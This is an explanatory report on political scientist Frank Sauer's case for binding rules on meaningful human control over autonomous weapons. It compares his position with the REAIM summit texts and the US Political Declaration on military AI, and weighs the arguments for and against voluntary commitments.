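# Frank Sauer on the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI

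## What the summits and the Political Declaration commit states to

Frank Sauer, head of research at the Metis Institute, is a political scientist at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich who studies nuclear weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence, according to the institute's page *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*. He belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scholars that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He argues for a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

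Since 2023 many governments have also endorsed voluntary texts on military AI. Two came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A third summit followed in A Coruña in 2026. The United States wrote another text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and launched it at the Hague summit.

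### Autonomous weapons and human control

To attack a target, armed forces find it, fix its position, track it, select it, engage it with force and then assess the effect. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) defines an autonomous weapon as one that completes this whole cycle without human intervention. The debate centres on the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging the target, because delegating them to a machine also delegates the decision to use force. A drone that flies itself between waypoints has some autonomy but is not an autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon because it circles over an area, waits for radar signals and attacks their source without human supervision. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time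 and place of the strike.

Sauer prefers the term "autonomy in weapon systems". Almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and nobody can tell by looking at it how much it depends on a human. Negotiators therefore cannot define a class of hardware and cap its numbers, as they once did with nuclear missiles. Much of the discussion has turned instead to meaningful human control, a phrase from the non-governmental organisation Article 36. It means that people can foresee a weapon's effects, intervene in its operation and be held responsible for the result. The control required depends on the case. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, an EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium teaching unit to which Sauer contributed, contrasts a defence system that shoots down incoming munitions within set limits of time and space with an attack in a cluttered environment, where humans have to decide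 with what, when and where to engage.

Rules on military AI can be binding or non-binding. A binding instrument, such as a treaty, creates legal duties for the states that join it. A non-binding one records political commitments, which a state can break without violating the law. Governments sometimes blur this distinction. Sauer notes, for example, that Germany described a set of non-binding principles from 2019 as "politically binding regulation".

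### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Those principles came from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. A clear majority of states want a binding instrument, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, but the United States is among those opposed. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* explains.

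Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* follows the chair's draft report through the 2023 session. The draft described autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention. China found the wording unclear and Russia said the group had not discussed it enough, so the group did not reach consensus on the description. The chair had also proposed ruling out weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and control. This was reduced to a sentence that states must not use weapons incapable of complying with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. Boulanin calls that sentence "rather tautological". The word "human" was also cut from a passage on human control, leaving only "control".

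States have given up weapons by consensus before, such as blinding lasers, but the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium points out that these were a niche capability and states lost little by giving them up. Militaries, however, consider autonomy comparable in importance to the change from the horse to the combustion engine.

The UN General Assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority. On 1 November 2023, its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and requested a report from the secretary-general, but it did not open treaty negotiations.

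### The Hague Call to Action

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first REAIM summit on 15 and 16 February 2023. They meant it to complement the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so they widened the subject to all military uses of AI, including command and control, logistics, personnel management, and search and rescue. Some 2,000 to 2,500 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, compared with about 200 at a usual session of the Geneva expert group.

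The 2023 REAIM summit produced a 25-point Call to Action (REAIM 2023). In the first sixteen points, the endorsers mostly record shared views. They promise to work towards keeping humans accountable for military decisions that involve AI, and they reiterate the importance of human oversight, bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity. They want military personnel to understand the systems they use, including the effects of biased data. In one point, they warn that a state may fall behind militarily if it adopts AI too slowly and may do inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough testing.

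The last nine points contain the call itself. The endorsers invite states to develop national strategies and principles, train people and exchange good practices. They ask researchers to offer practical solutions and companies to share their policies on responsible use, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The document does not contain the word "weapon".

Accounts differ on how many states endorsed the Call. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, spoke of more than 60 countries. Boulanin, Just Security and the American Journal of International Law all give 57, out of 80 governments that took part. The gap may be due to the procedure, since according to Boulanin states counted as endorsers unless they opted out. Courthouse News reported that twenty attending nations had not signed on the closing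 day, which leaves about 60, and a few more may have come off the list afterwards. The better figure is 57, which covers only states, although the Call is also open to companies and other organisations.

All permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China, endorsed the Call except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. India, Brazil, South Africa, Austria and Israel did not endorse it.

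### The Seoul Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The summit produced the 20-point Blueprint for Action, which REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) gives in full. The Blueprint is more specific than the Call. It lists applications that deserve "particular policy attention", including AI-enabled weapons, combat decision-support systems, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The endorsers name an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

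Point 9 contains the core principles. Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. States should maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. Personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. In another point, the endorsers encourage legal reviews and confidence-building measures. They also stress that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

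The Blueprint uses the verb "commit" three times. States commit to hold further discussions on measures for responsible AI, to cooperate on capacity-building, and to continue their dialogue.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports 61 supporting states and more than 90 represented at the ministerial meeting. Reuters reporter Lee counted 96 governments present in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. Roughly a third of those attending therefore withheld support, including China, which had endorsed the Call the year before. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) adds that Russia had not endorsed the Political Declaration and that Israel had endorsed none of the three texts.

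### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023 and revised it that November. The November text contains ten measures. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who worked on the Declaration, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks explain several of its word choices in a commentary with the same title (Steene and Jenks 2023).

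- A: Military organisations should adopt and implement the Declaration's principles.
- B: States should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, so that their use of military AI is consistent with international law. They should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians.
- C: Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons among them. Steene and Jenks note that other measures deal with use.
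- D: States should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate preferences, such as promotion software that favours soldiers with language skills.
- E: Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use military AI.
- F: Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to the state's own defence personnel, who should be able to audit them. Steene and Jenks say plainly that this does not extend to outsiders.
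- G: People who use these systems, or approve their use, should have enough training to judge them in context and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking.
- H: Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should design it for those.
- I: States should test systems rigorously across their whole life cycle, and monitor those that keep learning so that safety features do not degrade.
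- J: States should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

States that endorse the Political Declaration make six commitments. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation, support other efforts toward lawful use, continue discussions among themselves, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other states "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. The term "military AI capabilities" is very broad, covering weapons and intelligence systems as well as payroll and recruitment software.

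### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists. One asked states to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text has no nuclear passage, and in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS urged the United States to seek consensus on the nuclear norms it had removed. The February wording reappeared in point 5 of the Seoul Blueprint, ten months after the November text, so states that endorsed the Blueprint endorsed it too.

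A second deletion, which concerns weapons more directly, removed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the February measure on appropriate care. The November version no longer includes it, though measure G still refers to "context-informed judgments" and the introduction of a "responsible human chain of command and control".

Smaller edits also loosened the text. The earlier version asked states to take "effective" steps to ensure that they "only" used AI lawfully. The drafters changed "effective" to "appropriate" and removed "only". The ability to deactivate a misbehaving system had been a design requirement and became an example of a safeguard. The drafters also cut a line on how to apply the practices to arms exports. Other edits strengthened the text. The drafters added automation bias and the protection of civilians, and moved the twelfth measure, on continued discussions,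 into the separate list of commitments.

### Who endorsed the Declaration, and where it came from

No other state had publicly signed the February version. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries joined the United States on 13 November, for a total of 46. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, a Defense Department article from later that month, gives a total of 47. Either another state had joined or the two counts differ for reasons not given in either article. By January 2024 the total was 51, including the United States, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration* (2024), and by March it was 53.

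The March list that Breaking Defense describes includes Japan, Germany, Ukraine, Liberia, San Marino and Austria. Austria had not joined the Hague Call, and it led the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India are not on the list.

Much of the Declaration's content comes from American policy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", dates from 2012, and the department updated it in January 2023, three weeks before the Hague summit. With specified exceptions, it requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the update, said in January 2024 that several undersecretaries and the vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve a system at both stages. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example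 of the oversight described in measure C. The directive binds American officials, but a state that endorses the Declaration can decide for itself what counts as effective oversight by senior officials.

### What none of the three texts contains

The Call, the Blueprint and the Declaration create no legal duties. Their references to international law are to obligations that states already have, and Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration does not change or add to these obligations.

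They also do not provide for verification, a way for others to check whether a state keeps its commitments. The Blueprint uses the word twice, for the help AI might give in monitoring arms control agreements and for the technical testing of software. The Declaration comes closest with its promise to release information on implementation, but each state decides what is appropriate to release.

None of the three voluntary texts lists prohibited weapons, so a state could endorse all of them without having to rule out any particular type of autonomous weapon. By contrast, the two-tier approach that most states supported in Geneva in 2023 would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the rest.

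## The rules Sauer wants, and how the voluntary texts compare

No statement by Sauer about the REAIM summits or the Political Declaration has been found. Sauer's *List of Publications*, which runs to July 2026, has no title on either. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) came out a month after the United States revised the Declaration. It closes with a part on "political possibilities", but its published description mentions neither initiative. Sauer (2024) discussed international regulation in *An Ethical Mine Field?* a month after the Seoul summit, without naming either one.

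Sauer comes closest to discussing these texts in two remarks about regulation in general. In 2021, two years before the American text existed, he doubted that the CCW talks in Geneva would get beyond "soft law", by which he meant texts like a joint political declaration or a list of good practices. In the 2024 article he wanted states to write meaningful human control into a binding instrument. If that is out of reach for now, he wrote, they should at least quickly establish best practices and norms of responsible development. So he accepts voluntary norms as a fallback, but we can't infer from this what he thinks of the REAIM texts or the US declaration.

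### Three reasons for regulation

Sauer gives his reasons briefly in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen* ("Three theses on the national regulation of autonomy in weapon systems"), a 2023 book chapter, and at more length in the 2021 article. He does not object to autonomy as such, and he wants the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, to keep using it as it already does in the Patriot air-defence system and the combat systems of its frigates.

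One reason is that someone must be legally responsible when an autonomous weapon unlawfully harms civilians, and a machine cannot be. In *There's a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, an interview with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's journal International Reports, Sauer gives the example of a Kalashnikov gun turret with image recognition. It would probably have trouble telling soldiers from civilians, and it would almost certainly not recognize that a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. If it fired anyway, prosecutors would struggle to say who had committed the crime. Sauer concedes that machines may one day comply with the law better than they do now, and he does not base his case on law alone.

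Sauer's moral argument is based on human dignity. A weapon that selects a person by algorithm reduces that person to a data point and cannot understand what it means to take a life. This applies to soldiers as well as civilians, so better target recognition would not remove the objection. Sauer also worries about a society that uses such weapons, because nobody in it would have the decision to kill on their conscience.

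Critics reply that dignity has several meanings and no agreed definition. Sauer answers that proportionality is also hard to define, yet the law of war depends on it. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would have been using the passengers as mere instruments. The ruling shows that courts can apply the concept of dignity. It gives weaker support to his argument about soldiers, because an enemy may lawfully kill them and Sauer objects only to how the decision is made.

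The last reason is unintended escalation. Trading algorithms sometimes react to one another in ways nobody foresaw and cause a "flash crash" on the stock market. Sauer fears a "flash war", in which opposing weapons do the same before people can step in. He cites a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which players set their forces to full automatic to signal resolve, and the machines then used force when the players had not meant to. He also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missile launches to be a false alarm, partly on a gut feeling. We cannot tell how likely a flash war is from one wargame, an analogy from finance and a Cold War episode. But this argument should interest governments that care little about dignity, because a flash war would involve them too.

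### The proposed rules

In his 2023 chapter, Sauer proposes two rules for the Bundeswehr. It must keep meaningful human control over its weapons, and it must renounce both weapons that cannot ensure such control and weapons that target only people, using profiles such as facial features, gait or body temperature. The armed forces would then turn these rules into procedures for each setting, from a frigate to an infantry platoon.

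This is close to the two-tier approach under discussion at the UN. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, one tier would prohibit weapons with human target profiles and weapons whose effects nobody can foresee or confine to lawful targets. Under the other, states could use the remaining autonomous weapons against military objects, within limits such as a set area and period of time. The word "exclusively" makes Sauer's ban narrower in one respect. A drone that could switch between the profiles of a tank and a person would fall under the ban that the ICRC and many states suggest, but perhaps not under his. He probably did not intend this gap, since he then says that the remaining systems may attack "military target profiles".

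For Sauer, control requires a person who understands the situation and critically checks the machine's output. The person need not steer the weapon remotely, but pressing a button is not enough. His 2024 study for the Metis institute, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften*, illustrates the difference with two creatures from Greek myth. In the centaur model, the human is the head and the machine the body. A drone helps find a target, a soldier who knows the situation checks it critically, and the drone attacks. In the minotaur model, the machine is the head. A battle-management system generates targets and presents them under time pressure, and the operator approves one every few seconds or minutes without understanding what is there or why. A human is still formally responsible, but Sauer considers the control simulated.

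More autonomy can also mean more control. The 2024 article compares a German anti-tank mine from the Cold War with an imaginary successor. The old mine fires when a vehicle presses hard enough on a fibre-optic cable, so a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set it off. The new one would also check whether the vehicle looks, sounds and gives off heat like a Russian T-72 tank, and soldiers could switch it off from a distance. Sauer prefers the new mine because soldiers could foresee its effects better and intervene more easily, though he calls this a niche case.

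Anti-tank mines are an awkward case for the dignity argument, however, because a tank has a crew and no human decides when the mine kills them. Sauer acknowledges that he has argued against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. He answers that armed forces already accept this practice with anti-tank mines, which is true but only shows that it is customary. In practice he draws the line between weapons that target objects and weapons that target people, which leaves the crew unprotected.

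Sauer thinks the form of regulation is settled. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, a post on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, Marxsen (2026) partly disagrees and says the concept of human control still needs a sharper definition. Sauer's example of a mine supports Marxsen's point. Sauer asks whether one false alarm in a million would be safe enough or whether it should be one in ten million, and whether the mine should disable itself if it loses its radio link. He expects armed forces to answer differently, which means they could agree on the principle and still field very different weapons.

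The Seoul Blueprint is closer to Sauer's rules than the Political Declaration is. Its core principles of human responsibility, control and understanding resemble his, and it covers a system's entire life cycle, much as Sauer wants control in both a weapon's design and its use. But human involvement only has to be "appropriate", and each state decides what that means. The Declaration offers less on human involvement. In 2024 Sauer described a near-consensus that autonomy requires either meaningful human control or "appropriate levels of judgment". The American drafters had removed nearly the same phrase as the second from the Declaration the year before.

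### Why binding rules are needed and hard to reach

The risks Sauer describes are collective, and one state's restraint does not remove them. In the interview he explains the security dilemma, in which a government that cannot be sure its opponent will refrain from building autonomous weapons has a reason to build them itself. Both China and the United States see the danger. Chinese strategists write of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which people can no longer keep up with the fighting. Bob Work, who promoted military AI at the Pentagon under President Obama, said the United States did not want to be the first to reach that point but had to be ready to be the second. An agreement would let each country hold back without having to trust the other.

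Sauer thinks the leading powers would benefit most. Autonomy is largely software, much of it from civilian companies, and people can copy or steal it at almost no cost. The United States kept stealth aircraft to itself for years, but he does not expect anyone to have a monopoly like that on autonomy.

The main obstacle is that autonomy is so useful. A weapon that needs no radio link is harder to detect and has no link for an enemy to jam or hijack. One person can direct dozens or hundreds of drones. The weapon also reacts without waiting for a distant operator, and Sauer considers this speed the main motive for building it. Some supporters also argue on humanitarian grounds that machines do not panic or take revenge.

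The timing is also bad. Sauer describes an "arms control winter" in which states let old treaties lapse and do not negotiate new ones. By 2023 he thought it pointless to wait for the CCW, where he says nobody could expect consensus even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The members agreed on a text in September 2026. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the text is not binding and that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night. This is roughly the "soft law" Sauer predicted five years earlier.

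Verification is another problem, because inspectors would have no class of hardware to count. Sauer says he does not know whether anyone can solve this, because researchers have barely tried. He still wants rules. States sometimes break arms control agreements, but without a rule, other states have no legitimate basis for sanctions. This implies that he would not reject a treaty merely because it lacked verification. The Declaration also lacks verification, so by Sauer's reasoning its more serious shortcoming is that it is not binding.

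### A German guideline first

Because the Geneva talks had stalled, Sauer proposed in 2023 that Germany should adopt its own guideline first and use it to argue credibly for an international agreement, rather than wait for an agreement and then apply it at home. Germany's last three coalition agreements had rejected weapons beyond human control in a sentence or two, but the country had no official strategy. The United States had its directive, and France had adopted an ethics committee's report as its guideline.

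The 2024 Metis study adds practical reasons for a German guideline. Allies would find it easier to operate with German forces, and companies would know what they were allowed to develop. The public would see that the armed forces had recognised the risks. Some people feared that Germany would close off options too early, but the study argues that a guideline can stick to abstract principles and that the government can update it at any time.

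This flexibility also makes the guideline easy to loosen later, and other countries would have no say. A national guideline binds Germany's own soldiers and officials, which the Declaration does not do directly, but neither gives foreign governments a legal claim. By endorsing the Declaration, Germany promised to put its principles into practice, and a guideline like Sauer's would be one way to do so.

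Sauer had hoped that a national position would make Germany a more credible advocate of limits, but it can just as well lend credibility to a case for exceptions. Germany issued rules in 2026. That September, *Autonome Waffen*, Eckert's (2026) investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, reported that the government considered the use of weapons without human involvement possible in principle and was pressing for more leeway internationally.

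### Does restraint cost a military advantage?

Sauer's third thesis in the 2023 chapter is that regulation brings no military disadvantage. He argues that autonomous weapons against people are out of the question for the Bundeswehr anyway, and that it can use all other systems against military targets as long as it keeps control. Other countries may accept no limits, but he writes that this "hardly" matters militarily, which is a little weaker than the heading's claim of no disadvantage.

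If Germany fought an opponent who accepted no limits, Sauer would be right about combat at sea and in air defence. A German frigate may let its computer fire at incoming missiles, so it would react as fast as the opponent's ship. German mines and drones could also attack tanks autonomously where soldiers can foresee the effects.

The claim is harder to defend once the opponent jams radio links. The Metis study describes the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack). After a software update, it can select and attack targets automatically, and electronic warfare no longer affects it on its final approach. According to the study, NATO forces would never have certified it for use. The Lancet might therefore reach its target where a German drone that depends on its operator would fail. Germany could reduce this disadvantage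 by having a soldier choose a tank and letting the drone fly the last stretch alone, which Sauer's rules would probably allow in open country. In a town, he wants a human to handle both selection and engagement.

The gap would be largest for infantry, because the opponent could send cheap drones against soldiers without needing an operator for each drone. Germany's refusal to build such weapons is a political and moral choice that may be right, but it does not make the opponent's drones less dangerous.

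Sauer replies that machines cope badly with unfamiliar situations, so soldiers may want a human to decide for their own protection. An enemy can fool image recognition easily, as researchers did when they used reflective tape to make self-driving cars miss stop signs. Hansen and Sauer (2019), in *Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, also concluded that the American strategy on weapon autonomy brings no gain in security in the medium and long term. These are good reasons to expect less from unrestricted autonomy than its enthusiasts do. However, the stop-sign example dates from 2022 or earlier, and this part of the argument weakens as recognition improves. In his 2021 article, Sauer says that long-term risks outweigh short-term military benefits, so the rules would mean giving up some benefits. A fairer version of the thesis would be that a navy would give up almost nothing under the rules, infantry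 would give up something, and Sauer thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile.

### Three weapons under both sets of rules

Sauer's 2023 rules and the November 2023 text of the Declaration give different results for particular weapons. This report infers the comparison from the two texts. Sauer does not make it himself, although the frigate and the infantry drone are his examples.

Sauer would allow a frigate's missile defence system to select and fire at targets by itself. In the 2021 article, his conditions are that the crew limits the task to incoming anti-ship missiles and switches on the autonomous mode only for brief periods, in the uncluttered environment of the sea. He also considers a desperate case in which manned aircraft join a mass missile attack and the defensive fire endangers their pilots. He thinks this could be acceptable in hindsight, because nobody set out to have an algorithm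 kill people. The Declaration would also permit the system if the state gave it a well-defined use, tested it, trained the crew, put senior officials in charge of oversight and had safeguards such as an off switch. A navy that did all this would satisfy most of what Sauer wants.

For an infantry loitering munition used in a town, Sauer requires a human to select the target and decide on the attack, because there may be civilians in the next room and the situation can change while the drone is in the air. He would also reject the minotaur version, in which a soldier approves whatever the software proposes. Under the Declaration, a state could let the drone select targets without a human decision after the same reviews, tests and training as for the frigate. International humanitarian law might still prohibit a particular attack, but it would do so with or without the Declaration. The Declaration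 comes closest to Sauer's position in its measure on training people to resist automation bias, which addresses the minotaur problem but does not require a human decision.

This case is no longer hypothetical for Germany. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, reported in November that a German tank brigade was testing about 100 loitering munitions near the border with Belarus, and that a legal opinion from the Bundestag, the German parliament, cast doubt on whether the army could use them lawfully. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Bundestag, 2026), a paper by parliament's research service from the same month, lists criteria for human control that largely match Sauer's: understanding the system, foreseeing its effects, being able to intervene and attributing responsibility. It treats the loss of the data link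 as a special case, and Sauer's mine example also left a question open on this point.

Sauer wants the Bundeswehr to renounce weapons that target people by body heat, and the two-tier international agreement he favors would prohibit them for every state that joined. Better sensors would not change his position, because he objects to such weapons targeting soldiers as well as civilians. The Declaration has no such prohibition. A state that endorsed it would have to check that its use of the weapon was lawful, and in most places it would not be, since a heat sensor cannot tell a soldier from a farmer or a fighter from someone who has surrendered. But a government could claim that a closed military zone contained no civilians, complete its reviews and deploy the weapon there. It would still have to explain how the weapon spares the wounded, but if its own lawyers accepted the explanation, nothing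 else in the Declaration would prevent the deployment.

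## The case that voluntary commitments help and the case that they weaken binding rules

Campaigners for a treaty attacked the Political Declaration as soon as the United States presented it in The Hague. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023), Stop Killer Robots rated its commitments "among the weakest" that any state had proposed in the UN discussions. The campaign equated them with Russia's because neither government offered new international rules. Mary Wareham, arms advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, wrote that this was no time "to tinker with flawed political declarations" and urged the United States to help negotiate new law. Gizmodo reported that Ousman Noor, who handled the campaign's relations with governments, called the text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and that the campaign called it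 "toxic" and an attempt to "radically undermine" efforts toward a treaty.

All of this was about the February version, which still contained the phrase on human judgment that the drafters later removed. The campaigners had some reason to suspect Washington wanted a substitute for a treaty. The United States had proposed a voluntary "code of conduct" and had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in multilateral meetings, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. But a government's motive for writing a text doesn't determine the text's effect once other states have joined it.

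### A text that opponents of a treaty can sign

Supporters of voluntary texts point to the deadlock in Geneva, where states that reject a treaty can block one. A political declaration gives those states something to join. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the fullest version of this case in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024). Kahn points out that the endorsers come from all five of the UN's regional groups and range from Singapore, a leader in AI, to Malawi.

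The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* counts about 58 endorsers of the Political Declaration by November 2024, including Israel. Israel had opposed the two-tier approach in Geneva, and The Japan Times (2024) reported that it refused to back the Seoul Blueprint that September. If the count is right, Israel is a good example of the supporters' argument that a voluntary declaration can bring in states that reject other approaches.

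Critics reply that such states sign because signing requires so little of them. GIGA (2026), a paper from a Hamburg research institute, argues that without treaty duties and verification, a state that breaks its word faces no enforceable consequences. It adds that none of these initiatives specifies how autonomous a weapon can be before it becomes illegal.

The Declaration did lose some content in gaining wider membership. According to Lawfare, the drafters dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons because many signatories did not want to legitimise the weapons by agreeing to constrain them. This dilution was odd because the resistance apparently came from states that dislike nuclear weapons, not from military powers protecting their options, and because the sentence returned in the Seoul Blueprint.

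### Testing, training and the Cold War precedent

Kahn classes the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, the kind of arrangement Cold War rivals used to avoid a war neither wanted. Military AI can work flawlessly in tests and then fail in the field, and an adversary may mistake the failure for an attack. Better testing will reduce malfunctions, and governments that also explain what they are doing are less likely to misread one another. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, likewise said that the Declaration "creates a community for all states to exchange best practices", in an article carried by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

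Kahn's precedents include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1975 promise to announce large troop movements in advance. She argues that none of them did much alone, but that they reinforced one another and became norms over time.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, both superpowers took part in those three arrangements, but China and Russia have stayed out of the Declaration. Better testing may prevent an American malfunction, but if one happens anyway, the Declaration gives China no agreed way to interpret it. Second, the Cold War promises were specific. Other governments could tell whether a manoeuvre had been announced, but nobody outside a ministry can tell whether its training was "appropriate".

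The Singapore-based analyst Teeratanabodee wants the summits to succeed but makes a similar complaint about the Hague Call in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023). The Call invites states to write national strategies but sets no plan that anyone could track. Teeratanabodee suggested that each supporter draw up a roadmap and report on it at the next summit. Teeratanabodee also said that companies and non-governmental organisations should help with the drafting, which they had not done in The Hague despite talk of including them. Kahn partly agrees. She wants a way to measure progress and calls the Declaration a starting point that "cannot be the only step".

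### Uses beyond weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI. Kahn notes that civilian agreements don't fill the gap, since they usually exempt the armed forces, as the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety did in November 2023. Software that proposes targets for a human to approve may fall outside both kinds of agreement. Sauer calls such a system a minotaur, so the gap also matters for his idea of control.

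The campaigners agree that these systems are dangerous. Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), published before the Seoul summit, cites a system that suggested human targets to Israeli forces in Gaza, and American software that identified military objects in Iraq and Syria. The campaigners complain that governments discuss responsible use without saying whether such uses are acceptable. They also distrust the setting, because the summit was also a trade exhibition for companies that profit when armies buy more AI.

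Supporters of voluntary commitments have the stronger argument about scope, because the voluntary texts cover more uses of military AI than the proposed treaty would. A ban on autonomous weapons alone could push armed forces towards software that a human only nominally controls. But the voluntary texts restrict none of the uses they cover. The Seoul endorsers, for example, said only that decision support deserves attention and set no limit on it.

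### The trouble with "responsible AI"

Several scholars object to the term "responsible AI". *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris that grew out of a panel at the first REAIM summit, collects their arguments. Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis call the concept "more or less an empty shell", since only a few states have explained what they mean by it. Each government can therefore define responsibility to suit what it already does. Officials at the summit also tended to describe their own side's military AI as responsible and everyone else's as irresponsible, which makes a common rule look like a concession to a rival.

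Elke Schwarz argued at the summit that responsibility must include deciding when not to use AI at all, especially where lives are at stake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether armed forces will use AI responsibly, and wants binding international rules if they will not. The post concludes that they will not, at least in the near future. The critics' case is most serious here, because once diplomats ask how to use a weapon responsibly, they have more or less assumed that someone will use it.

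Supporters reply that political declarations can serve as "building blocks" for common standards. CNAS (2024) calls the American text "a blueprint for a growing consensus". In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn warn that armed forces are adopting AI quickly and that treaty negotiators may end up regulating systems they no longer understand. They see REAIM as a bridge between diplomats who want restrictions and militaries that want to know how to use AI safely. Michael Horowitz is hardly neutral, since the University of Pennsylvania credits him with writing the Declaration, but the worry is reasonable. Even Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the arms maker Saab, wanted more guidance, and told the summit that international humanitarian law "is not precise enough".

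If law follows practice, however, the building-block argument works only if the shared practice is better than what armies would have done anyway. The Opinio Juris post warns that armed forces are already changing the human role in warfare, in some cases by leaving operators less room for critical reflection. If lawyers codified that practice, they would write this reduced human role into law.

### Whether the two tracks compete

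Stop Killer Robots warned states in 2024 not to "get distracted" from a UN mandate for treaty negotiations. Ministers and diplomats have limited time, and a government that has signed a declaration can tell voters it has acted. The campaign also noted that the US launched its Political Declaration one week before a conference on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica.

That conference went well for the campaigners. According to the Opinio Juris post, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called there for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. The Declaration did not distract these states, but many of them already wanted a treaty. Undecided states would be a better test of whether the Declaration draws support away from one.

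Supporters deny that voluntary commitments compete with binding rules. Kahn expects the UN talks and the Declaration to reinforce each other, and the governments behind REAIM's 2026 text say they want to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives". Some people inside the REAIM process also want binding rules. Denise Garcia, a member of the expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit, has called for such rules on autonomous weapons, as heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports. The commission also recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, but governments left this out of the 2026 text, according to RSIS (2026).

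### When earlier campaigns won a ban

Sauer has studied how states come to ban a weapon. In 2021 he and Elvira Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. They drew on research into how international norms arise, and looked at how campaigners described the problem and won over governments and the public, and at where the negotiations took place.

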